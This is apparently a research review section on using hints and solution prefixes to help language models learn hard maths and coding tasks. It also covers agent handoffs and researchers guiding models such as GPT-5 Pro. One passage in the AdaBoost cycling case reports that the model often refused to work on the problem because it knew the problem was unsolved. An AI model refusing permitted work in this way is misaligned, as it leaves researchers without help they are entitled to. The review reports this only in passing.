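### Why training stalls when every attempt fails

Most of this research uses a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and the software gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. It then computes

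advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.)

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from them. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

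If a hint helps one of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward becomes 1/8. The successful attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125, so the update is no longer zero.

Researchers add hints to training in two ways. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives hints only after every attempt in a group has failed, continues until an attempt succeeds, and replaces one of the failures with that success. Most other methods give the hint to the whole group, so the attempts are compared with each other on the easier version of the problem. Neither approach trains the model to write the hint.

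### Training with prefixes of human solutions

Qu and colleagues used their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, on 256 problems after it had failed all 128 attempts at each. For each problem, they tried prefixes of a human-written solution, ending at evenly spaced points, and kept the shortest one that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training questions included the prefix and an instruction to build on it, and the other half gave the same problems without help.

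They then tested the model without hints, on the training problems and on two 2025 competitions, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
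| Hard and 256 easy problems, no hints | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems, hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, no hints | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on the hard problems, hints let it solve about 10% more of them within 16 attempts, or about 25 problems. But most of the rise in pass@1 came from training without hints. Such training can work because the model makes many more attempts during it than the 128 used to select the problems, and one lucky success is enough for the updates to begin.

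Qu and colleagues also highlight a rise from 48% to 58% on AIME 2025, but this compares the untrained model with one trained on a mixture of hard and easy problems with hints. A model trained on the same mixture without hints scored 57.2%, so hints account for only 1.6 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. On HMMT, hints added between 1 and 7 points, depending on the mixture.

Hints made the largest difference when easy problems outnumbered hard ones. When training included 1,000 easy problems, the model's pass@1 on the hard problems reached 14.0% with hints but only 2.2% without them. Qu and colleagues attribute the low score without hints to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards and this hinders progress on problems where it earns none. Real training sets usually contain many easy problems,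 so this may be the most useful result for developers.

The scores on the hard problems come from the same problems the model trained on, so it may partly have learned their answers from its own rewarded attempts. The competition scores don't have this weakness.

Training the model to write out the human solutions worked much worse than using them as hints. A model that imitated the full solutions scored 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME, well below its AIME score before any training.

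### Why the benefit might outlast the hint

During training, the model practises finishing solutions from a point it would rarely reach alone. Why should that help when it has to start from the beginning without a hint?

Qu and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, as noted earlier, a model's ability to follow instructions lets it build on a prefix it would almost never write. Second, reasoning models often revisit earlier steps, so a hinted attempt may return to ideas close to the start of the problem and give the model practice at succeeding from there too. When the model later works alone, it only has to reach one of these familiar points.

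To test the second part, the researchers trained another copy of the model with an instruction not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the partial solution. This copy did better on the hard problems with hints but worse without them. The researchers also compared unaided solutions to one inequality problem. The model trained with the ordinary instruction explored extreme cases and patterns, as the human solution did, while the other model used a different approach.

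The result fits their explanation, but a simpler one fits too. A model that restates the hint writes the hint's ideas itself, and if the attempt succeeds, the update makes the model more likely to write them again. Training with the ordinary instruction may therefore have taught the model part of the human solution by paraphrase. The experiment can't distinguish this from the effect of backtracking, and it doesn't test the role of instruction-following.

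### Does choosing successful prefixes bias the evidence?

Qu and colleagues chose prefixes that had led to a correct answer. Some of those successes were probably luck, so they can't show how well the prefixes work. The paper doesn't report how often the untrained model solved the problems on new attempts with the chosen prefixes. POPE is therefore weaker evidence about how well an untrained model uses hints than its final scores might suggest.

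The unaided scores after training are not biased in this way, because the researchers kept the problems on which no prefix had worked and tested every version of the model on the same problems without hints. A prefix that succeeded by luck is also likely to be too short to help much, which would make training with hints look worse.

### Prefixes from the model's own rare successes

Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, needed no human solutions. They started with 1,000 problems on which a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until it had solved each problem once. They cut each correct trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trained the model on the 1,000 original problems and 3,000 copies that each included the start of a correct trace.

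On AIME 2025, the model's unaided pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. On the training problems, its final unaided accuracy was 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method. In this comparison, each method used the same amount of computation, and PrefixRL's total included the search for correct traces.

In separate experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, and the model still improved on the originals. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths close to those used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When they trained only on very long prefixes, the gains took longer to reach problems with no prefix, but they were measurable there after 800 steps.

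A model can't make large gains in solving problems unaided just by getting better at finishing solutions. Suppose it writes a useful opening in one attempt out of 1,000 and then succeeds 10% of the time. If training makes it succeed every time after that opening, its unaided solve rate by this route rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. To do much better, it must also write useful openings more often, although the training never adjusted it on any text before the cut.

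That can happen because the same weights produce every part of a response. Setlur and colleagues looked for signs of it on two hard problems by counting keywords for particular strategies. On one, more than half of the prefixed problems mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. This share fell steadily during training, while Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations, became more common. The openings of the model's unaided attempts changed in the same way. So the model wasn't just memorising the prefixes, at least on this problem.

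In another experiment, a model trained on one hard problem while the prompt also included a second problem and its full solution. When the two problems were related, the model reached a pass@4 of 63% on the first and 60% on the second, which it was never trained to solve. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached only 18% on that problem. Including an unrelated second problem gave no such benefit. The experiment involved only three problems, but it suggests that models can learn from solutions they only read, if those solutions are relevant to what they are practising.

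For Llama, prefixes written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well as its own. This agrees with Li and Goyal's finding that models did not do best with the guide whose traces they had learned from.

### Other kinds of hints

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) added the first half of a solution to each question, then only the first quarter later in training. The hints came from DeepSeek-R1's polished solutions, not its raw reasoning traces. The researchers selected the 26,000 hardest problems from a collection of 220,000, added the hints, and kept the problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts even with the hint. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.3% on AIME 2025 without hints, up from 49.5%. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy was 63.3% when the hint was shortened during training and 60.3% when it stayed at half a solution.

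They argue that hints speed up training because the chance of solving a whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each part right. If the model gets each half right once in 1,000 attempts, it needs a million attempts on average to solve the problem alone, but only a thousand when given the first half.

Scaf-GRPO uses three kinds of hints, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote for each problem: a key concept, a plan and a concrete calculation step. During the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints, because it may only need practice with the answer format. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets the most abstract hint first, then more concrete ones until an attempt succeeds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% accuracy on seven benchmarks after this training, compared with 45.2% after ordinary training.

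Agrawal and colleagues point out a mismatch in methods of this kind. The attempts come from a question with a hint, and the update improves the model's answers to that question, but users will ask the question without the hint. Their method, Off-Context GRPO, multiplies each attempt's advantage by

probability of the response without the hint / probability of the same response with the hint.

If p is the solve rate without the hint and q the rate with it, this weight averages p/q over successful responses and (1 − p)/(1 − q) over failed ones. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time alone and 50% with the hint, the averages are 0.02 and 1.98. A success that depended on the hint therefore gets almost no weight, while a failure despite the hint counts about double. The correction directs training toward unaided performance, but it also removes much of the positive signal that the hint was supposed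 to restore.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 MATH problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts, using the shortest of five prefix lengths that led to a success. Average pass@1 on three other benchmarks was 31.7%, compared with 27.8% after ordinary training. The researchers' own versions of POPE and PrefixRL reached 30.3% and 28.4%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PrefixRL scored 16.4%, below the 17.6% of ordinary training. The benefit of hints may therefore carry over less well in small models, but that comparison rests on a single training run per method.

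*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* proposes using a steering vector in place of the hint after training. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer. The method, called ASH, trains the model on each problem both with and without the first half of a solution. At the same time, it adjusts the vector to make the model more likely to write the responses it gave with the hint when it sees only the question. The 15,000 problems were a random sample of those with fairly short solutions and were not selected for difficulty.

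The researchers first trained models with QuestA's half-solution hints and tested them on the training problems. When they removed the hints, pass@8 fell by 27.3 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 10.8 for a 4-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the models had come to rely on the hints. But half a solution makes a problem easier for any model, so a gap would exist even after perfect training. On four competition benchmarks without hints, these models scored slightly below models trained with ordinary GRPO, which is better evidence of a problem. The lower scores conflict with QuestA's own results, perhaps because the training problems were easier or the hints never became shorter.

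With ASH, removing the hints lowered pass@8 by 21.3 and 8.1 points, and adding the steering vector recovered about half of the loss. Because the vector is the same for every problem, it can't contain the missing idea for any particular one. A half-solution may therefore help partly by putting the model into a better general way of working. If so, some of the benefit of hints in ordinary tests may also be unrelated to the ideas they contain. Training a vector with irrelevant hints of the same length would show how much of the effect requires a correct solution.

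The table compares the six methods. All results are without hints in the question.

| Method | Hint | Problems that receive hints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Shortest successful prefix of a human solution | No success in 128 attempts | AIME 2025: 53.1%, against 49.6% with ordinary training on the same problems |
| PrefixRL | 40% to 80% of a correct trace, usually the model's own | No success in 512 attempts | AIME 2025: 61.3%, up from 38.2% |
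| QuestA | First half, then first quarter, of a solution by DeepSeek-R1 | Hardest of a large collection, at most 4 of 8 solved with the hint | AIME 2025: 62.3%, up from 49.5% |
| Scaf-GRPO | Concept, plan or calculation step | Every attempt fails after the first 15% of training | Seven benchmarks: 50.9%, against 45.2% with ordinary training |
| Off-Context GRPO | Shortest successful prefix of a reference solution | No success in 64 attempts | Three benchmarks: 31.7%, against 27.8% with ordinary training |
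| ASH | First half of a solution, later a steering vector | Random sample | Four benchmarks, pass@8, 4-billion-parameter model: 55.8%, against 50.5% with ordinary training |

The gains for PrefixRL and QuestA look largest partly because the table measures them against the model before training. The other four rows compare training with hints to training without hints, which is the fairer measure of what hints add.

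### New ability or better sampling?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Li and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, that found training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. A model trained this way gives its best answers more reliably but explores fewer alternatives.

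Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can help show whether training let the model solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If training raises a problem's solve rate from 10% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 40 points, but pass@64 barely changes because it was already above 99%. A rise in pass@k at large k means the model now solves problems it previously failed even with many attempts.

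Several results suggest that training with hints does more than improve reliability. POPE's advantage over ordinary training on the hard problems grew from 2 points at k = 1 to almost 10 at k = 16, and PrefixRL's lead on AIME 2025 grew from 18 points at k = 8 to 28 at k = 64. Before QuestA training, one model failed to solve 11 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 32 attempts, and afterwards it failed to solve five. Chance may explain one or two of those six, since Xu and colleagues also saw some apparently new solutions when they reran an untrained model.

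Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for smaller models. With Off-Context GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model had an average pass@1 of 25.2%, compared with 23.5% with ordinary training, but its pass@16 was slightly lower, at 45.8% compared with 46.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with pass@1 rising from 17.6% to 19.4% and pass@16 falling from 39.0% to 38.5%. These models seem to have become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

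The choice of training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained the same model on either easy or hard problems, without hints. Training on easy problems lowered pass@k at large k compared with the untrained model, while training on hard problems raised it, but slowly. Adding hints to the hard problems sped up training. The harm that the sceptics found may therefore come from practising what the model can already do, and hints help to avoid such practice.

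Even the favourable results don't prove that a model gained an ability it completely lacked, since a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts will usually look unsolved after 32. In the main PrefixRL experiments, the prefixes came from the model's own correct solutions, so it could already solve every training problem on rare occasions. Making those solutions common is still a real gain, because a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't check 1,000 answers.

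### Using a hint and learning to do without it

Even if an untrained model can use a hint, it may not learn to work without one. Agrawal and colleagues give an invented example in which a model chooses between a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method that works equally often in both cases. Training only on hinted questions would push the model towards the shortcut until it solved every problem with the hint and none without it.

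Conversely, a model may learn a lot from hints that it uses badly. If a hint leads to success only 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 34% of the time, and each such group produces an update. A developer can train with that 5% success rate, though it is far too low for an overseer to rely on.

Training can also make a model better at using hints. It did so when Qu and colleagues told their model not to repeat the partial solution, and it may have done so in Li and Goyal's experiment with reinforcement learning. A high success rate with hints late in training is therefore not evidence about the model before training. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the model with and without hints, before and after training, on problems left out of training.

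This difference also removes much of the apparent conflict with Li and Goyal's low guidability scores. If a model succeeded on 9.2% of attempts (the best score on the shared failures) at every problem, 54% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so reinforcement learning would have many successes to learn from.

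## Partial help in longer work by agents and researchers

The hints described so far were text showing partial work toward a short answer. In a software project or a research problem, half-finished work can also include edited files, test results and abandoned plans, and often nobody knows which parts are right.

Many tests on longer work use agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, reads the output and chooses the next command. A trajectory is the record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their outputs.

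### One model takes over from another

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. The researchers paired a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol) and tested switches in both directions.

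The model taking over always found the files as the other model had left them. It also received one of the following:

- the full trajectory
- a summary by the model that was leaving
- a summary that it wrote itself after reading the trajectory
- only a note that another agent had worked on the task

The models switched at seven points. In runs that the weaker model started, Haiku took an average of 47 steps before the switch and Luna took 10, more than half of the 80 and 14 steps they needed to finish alone. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven points. The models' solo scores differ between directions because the comparison covers only tasks on which a switch took place.

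| | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Edits and full trajectory | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Edits and summary by the model leaving | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Edits and summary by the model taking over | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
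| Edits only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

When a stronger model took over, removing the trajectory raised its score by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). When a weaker model took over, removing the trajectory lowered its score by 4.7 and 5.6 points respectively, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

The stronger models would have done better still by starting again. Even without the trajectory, Opus scored 6.8 points lower than it did alone and Sol 4.0 points lower, so the weaker models' edits probably hurt their performance too. Starting again with Opus was also cheaper, at $0.90 per task including Haiku's discarded run, compared with $1.61 when Opus took over with the full trajectory. Most of the extra cost came from the long trajectory, which made each Opus step about 2.2 times as expensive as with Haiku's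 summary.

### Whose reasoning is worth inheriting

Switching from a stronger model to a weaker one resembles the hint experiments, because the stronger model acts as the guide and the weaker one as the tested model. Handing over both the stronger model's edits and its trajectory raised Haiku's score by 11.0 points and Luna's by 17.4. The edits alone accounted for 6.3 and 11.8 of those points, and the trajectory added the rest. Without the trajectory, the weaker models also took 1.6 to 2.0 times as many steps as with the stronger model's summary, presumably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had learned about the code.

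These are gains in average accuracy on tasks that the weaker models often solved on their own. The group of tasks that SWE-bench's annotators expected to take a person more than an hour comes closest to testing problems the models fail. Haiku solved about 15% of these alone and about 36% after inheriting Opus's edits and trajectory. Regression to the mean can't explain this rise, because the annotators' time estimates don't depend on Haiku's results. However, the group averaged only 27 tasks.

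Difficulty continuing unfamiliar text can't by itself explain the opposite effects in the two directions, because removing the trajectory should then have helped the weaker models too. Opus's main problem also wasn't that it mistook Haiku's work for its own. Telling Opus that a different model had written it raised its score only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

A likelier explanation is that the weaker model's trajectory contains more wrong diagnoses, which mislead the stronger model much as a model's own failed reasoning can. When the stronger model took over later, its shortfall compared with working alone grew from about 7 to 12 points for Opus and from 11 to 20 for Sol. Task difficulty probably doesn't explain this growth, even though harder tasks run longer, because the stronger models working alone scored almost the same on the tasks with earlier and later takeovers.

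Ganz and colleagues did not sort the trajectories by whether they were correct so far, so the study can't separate the effect of the first model's ability from the effect of its work being correct. A correct partial trajectory from Haiku might help Opus, and a mistaken one from Opus might mislead Haiku. Opus alone failed about a quarter of the tasks on which it handed over to Haiku, so some of its unfinished work was probably wrong. Sorting the trajectories would show whether an agent should consider which model did the earlier work or only whether that work is correct.

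The type of task also matters. On 200 questions that require long web searches, Sol took over from Luna with the full trajectory and recovered 96% of the gap between the two models' scores. Luna's searches did little harm, perhaps because a page of search results is easier to ignore than a faulty edit. But inheriting 23 steps of searching didn't help Sol much, shortening its own work only from 33 steps to 30. On tasks where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, results were better when the stronger Claude model went last, because only the last model saw the complete task.

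### Handing over just before the decisive step

In the handoff study, nobody knew whether the inherited work would lead to a solution. *Before They Can Solve* avoids this problem, since it uses only runs that succeeded. Its purpose is to predict which base models will become good coding agents after further training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect successful runs by leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.
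2. Replay each run and use the task's tests to find the first change to the code that makes them pass. This is the decisive step.
3. Show the base model everything before that step, with the files in the same state.
4. Let it take up to three steps of its own, and repeat this up to 32 times.

Five of the six base models tested on SWE-bench Verified solved nothing without help. When started just before the decisive step, those five solved 18% to 68% of 98 tasks within eight attempts, and 36% to 84% within 32. On 120 tasks from DeepSWE, a harder collection, they solved 2.5% to 46% within 32 attempts.

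The researchers compared the ranking of ten base models with the ranking of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. With DeepSWE tasks and 32 attempts, the rank correlation was 0.951, where 1 means an identical order. Only two of the 45 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Among the ordinary coding benchmarks they tried, the highest correlation was 0.830, while HumanEval, which asks for short standalone functions, had a correlation of −0.394. Ten models is a small sample, and different companies trained the final versions in different ways. But when the researchers gave three of the base models identical further training, the final scores followed the order predicted by a version of the test built from a third collection of tasks.

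A related measure, which doesn't require the model to attempt the task, is the number of bits per byte (in the sense used earlier for hints) that the base model needs to reproduce the recorded decisive action. This measure gave a correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.915 when the researchers averaged over every step of the run. How well a model reproduces the step that solves the task therefore seems more predictive than how well it reproduces the other steps.

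The base models failed largely because they couldn't operate the tools, so the jump from 0% to as much as 84% is weaker evidence than it looks that partial help lets a model solve problems it never solves alone. The one exception, a Qwen model, solved 20.2% alone, although its trained version ranked only fourth of the six. The inherited trajectory gave the models examples of correctly formatted commands as well as the stronger model's investigation of the fault up to that point. The software also supplied a statement that the investigation was complete, a request for a single edit and the opening characters of the command. In a trial on eight tasks, supplying those characters raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%.

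To find out how much of the gain came from that investigation, a researcher could give the models a successful trajectory from an unrelated project, which would teach only the format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) partly addresses this. It gives base models only the first few steps of another model's run on the same task, and these steps are checked to make sure they contain neither the solution nor the final code. They may show how the project is organised or open a relevant file, but the model has to find and fix the fault itself.

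### Telling an agent the strategy

A researcher can also give an agent only a strategy, without any finished work. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, had agents measure how a material conducts and stores heat. Each agent designed heating experiments, fitted a supplied simulator to the results and gave a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator left out real physical effects, such as that of a glued joint in the sample, and nobody told the agent.

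On those tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the truth 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. The successful models designed experiments in which the simulator's flaw hardly mattered, for example by heating the sample gently. When the researchers stated this strategy in the prompt, scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The score penalises wide ranges, and penalises ranges that miss the truth much more. The agents' errors became smaller, but the share of ranges that contained the truth barely changed.

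Opus 5.5 gained far more from extra reasoning. At its highest settings, its score improved more than tenfold without any hint, though the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning for such gains. The hint supplied a strategy, but much of the difficulty was in carrying it out. Even when Opus correctly named the missing physics, only 77% of its ranges contained the true value, while all of Astra's did.

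### Researchers guiding models

Much of what people believe about hints in research comes from individual cases. In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao tried o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a hard problem in complex analysis. He found that o1 could reach a correct solution with "a lot of hints and prodding" but did not produce the key ideas itself (quoted in Willison, 2024). He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The account does not include the number of attempts with or without hints, so it is only an expert's impression of one model. That impression is also out of date, since OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, a profile from March 2026, reports that Tao considers current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

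*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a better documented case. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. A symmetry is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found three unexpected ones, in work the model couldn't access.

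GPT-5 Pro reasoned for about five minutes and wrongly answered that there were none. Lupsasca then opened a new conversation and first asked about the same equation in flat space, without the black hole. The model found those symmetries in about ten minutes. When Lupsasca repeated the original question in that conversation, the model reasoned for 18 minutes and answered correctly.

Lupsasca concludes that the warm-up mattered, which is plausible because the two equations have the same symmetry structure. But the report records only one attempt without the warm-up and one with it. If GPT-5 Pro solved the problem on half of its attempts with or without the warm-up, a failure followed by a success would occur a quarter of the time. People are also more likely to write up that sequence than two failures or two successes.

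Lupsasca is surely right that the answer is too intricate to be a lucky guess. But the retry may still have been lucky, because the model may derive the answer properly on some attempts and give up early on others. The failed attempt was indeed much shorter. Ten attempts, five with the warm-up and five without, could have settled the matter. If only the five with the warm-up had succeeded, the probability of that split by chance alone would be 1 in 252.

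In one case from the same report, the hint was unfinished research. A published paper had proved that a certain property of gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function, holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this paper and asked for a better bound. The model proved the property for step sizes up to 1.5/L. A revised version of the paper, which the model did not see, had meanwhile reached 1.75/L, the best possible value.

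GPT-5 Pro's proof was a variant of the one in the paper it had read, while the optimal human proof needed a cleverer combination of inequalities. The unfinished work may therefore have given the model a good starting point but also kept it close to a weaker method. Bubeck and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5 Pro could have reached 1.5/L without the paper, but they do report that OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for hours, derived 1.75/L from the question alone.

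### A hint that turned out to be unnecessary

One case from 2026 includes attempts both with and without the main hint. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how, in May, an internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Inspired by its proof, four mathematicians disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which said that for any large finite set of numbers, either the sums or the products of its pairs must take nearly as many different values as possible.

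Someone then gave GPT-5.5 Pro the unit-distance proof and told it to disprove the sum-product conjecture in the same way, which it did. The model did not need this hint, though the transcript alone might suggest it did. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) ran the same model eight times without it. Seven runs produced correct proofs, and in the eighth the model pointed out the gap in its own argument. OpenAI had released the model before anyone published a disproof, and Huang switched off web search, so the model could not have looked the proof up.

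The model solved the problem in seven of eight runs. This is compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from 47% to 99.7%, but not with a rate near zero. Two of the seven proofs used a different construction from the human one, so the model had more than one way to succeed.

The model still had some help in Huang's runs. The prompt presented the result as a theorem that mathematicians had recently proved, which revealed that the conjecture was false. Without that knowledge, one could run separate attempts to prove and disprove the conjecture, using about twice as much computation. The hint is therefore worth about one bit, measured by the search it saves.

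Even a hint this small can matter if a model keeps working in the wrong direction. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) studied whether AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one, always settles into a repeating cycle. GPT-5.4 Pro repeatedly tried and failed to prove that it does, until the researchers explicitly told it to look for a disproof. The project eventually produced a counterexample, but it took over 100 prompts in about two weeks, so it is not possible to tell how much that one instruction contributed. The model also often refused to work on the problem because it recognised that the problem was unsolved.

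Some prompts help mainly by keeping a model from giving up. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a successful prompt that consisted mostly of such instructions. Its instructions included dividing the work among up to 64 agents, not dismissing the problem as unsolved, and spending at least eight hours before considering giving up. Hinted and unaided attempts should therefore include the same encouragement. Otherwise, researchers may credit a mathematical hint for gains that came from making the model work longer.

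### When one prompt is enough

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (February 2026) still advised researchers that a model rarely solves a deep open problem in one go. It recommended a dialogue in which the researcher corrects mistakes or supplies an overall proof strategy for the model to fill in.

By the autumn, a single prompt was often enough for an ordinary open problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol each conjecture with its paper and a plain request to prove or refute it. The model proposed 33 proofs and 49 counterexamples, together covering 41% of the conjectures. Another copy of the model reviewed these and accepted between 80% and 85%. Some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably meant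 to exclude.

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol Pro the unresolved conjectures together with the failed attempts, which added 26 proposed solutions. They then passed what remained to GPT-6 Astra Pro, which added 17. The failed attempts may have helped, since the researchers saw real progress in some of them. But each round also used a stronger model, and the coding results suggest that a stronger model may do better without a weaker one's notes. Running each model with and without the failed attempts would show whether the attempts or the stronger model made more difference.

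After all three rounds, 75 conjectures remained unresolved. They are hard enough for a test of hints, but they have no known solutions from which to take the hints. The sum-product conjecture had a new human disproof that GPT-5.5 Pro could not have seen, but the conjecture was too easy to test whether the model could use a hint.
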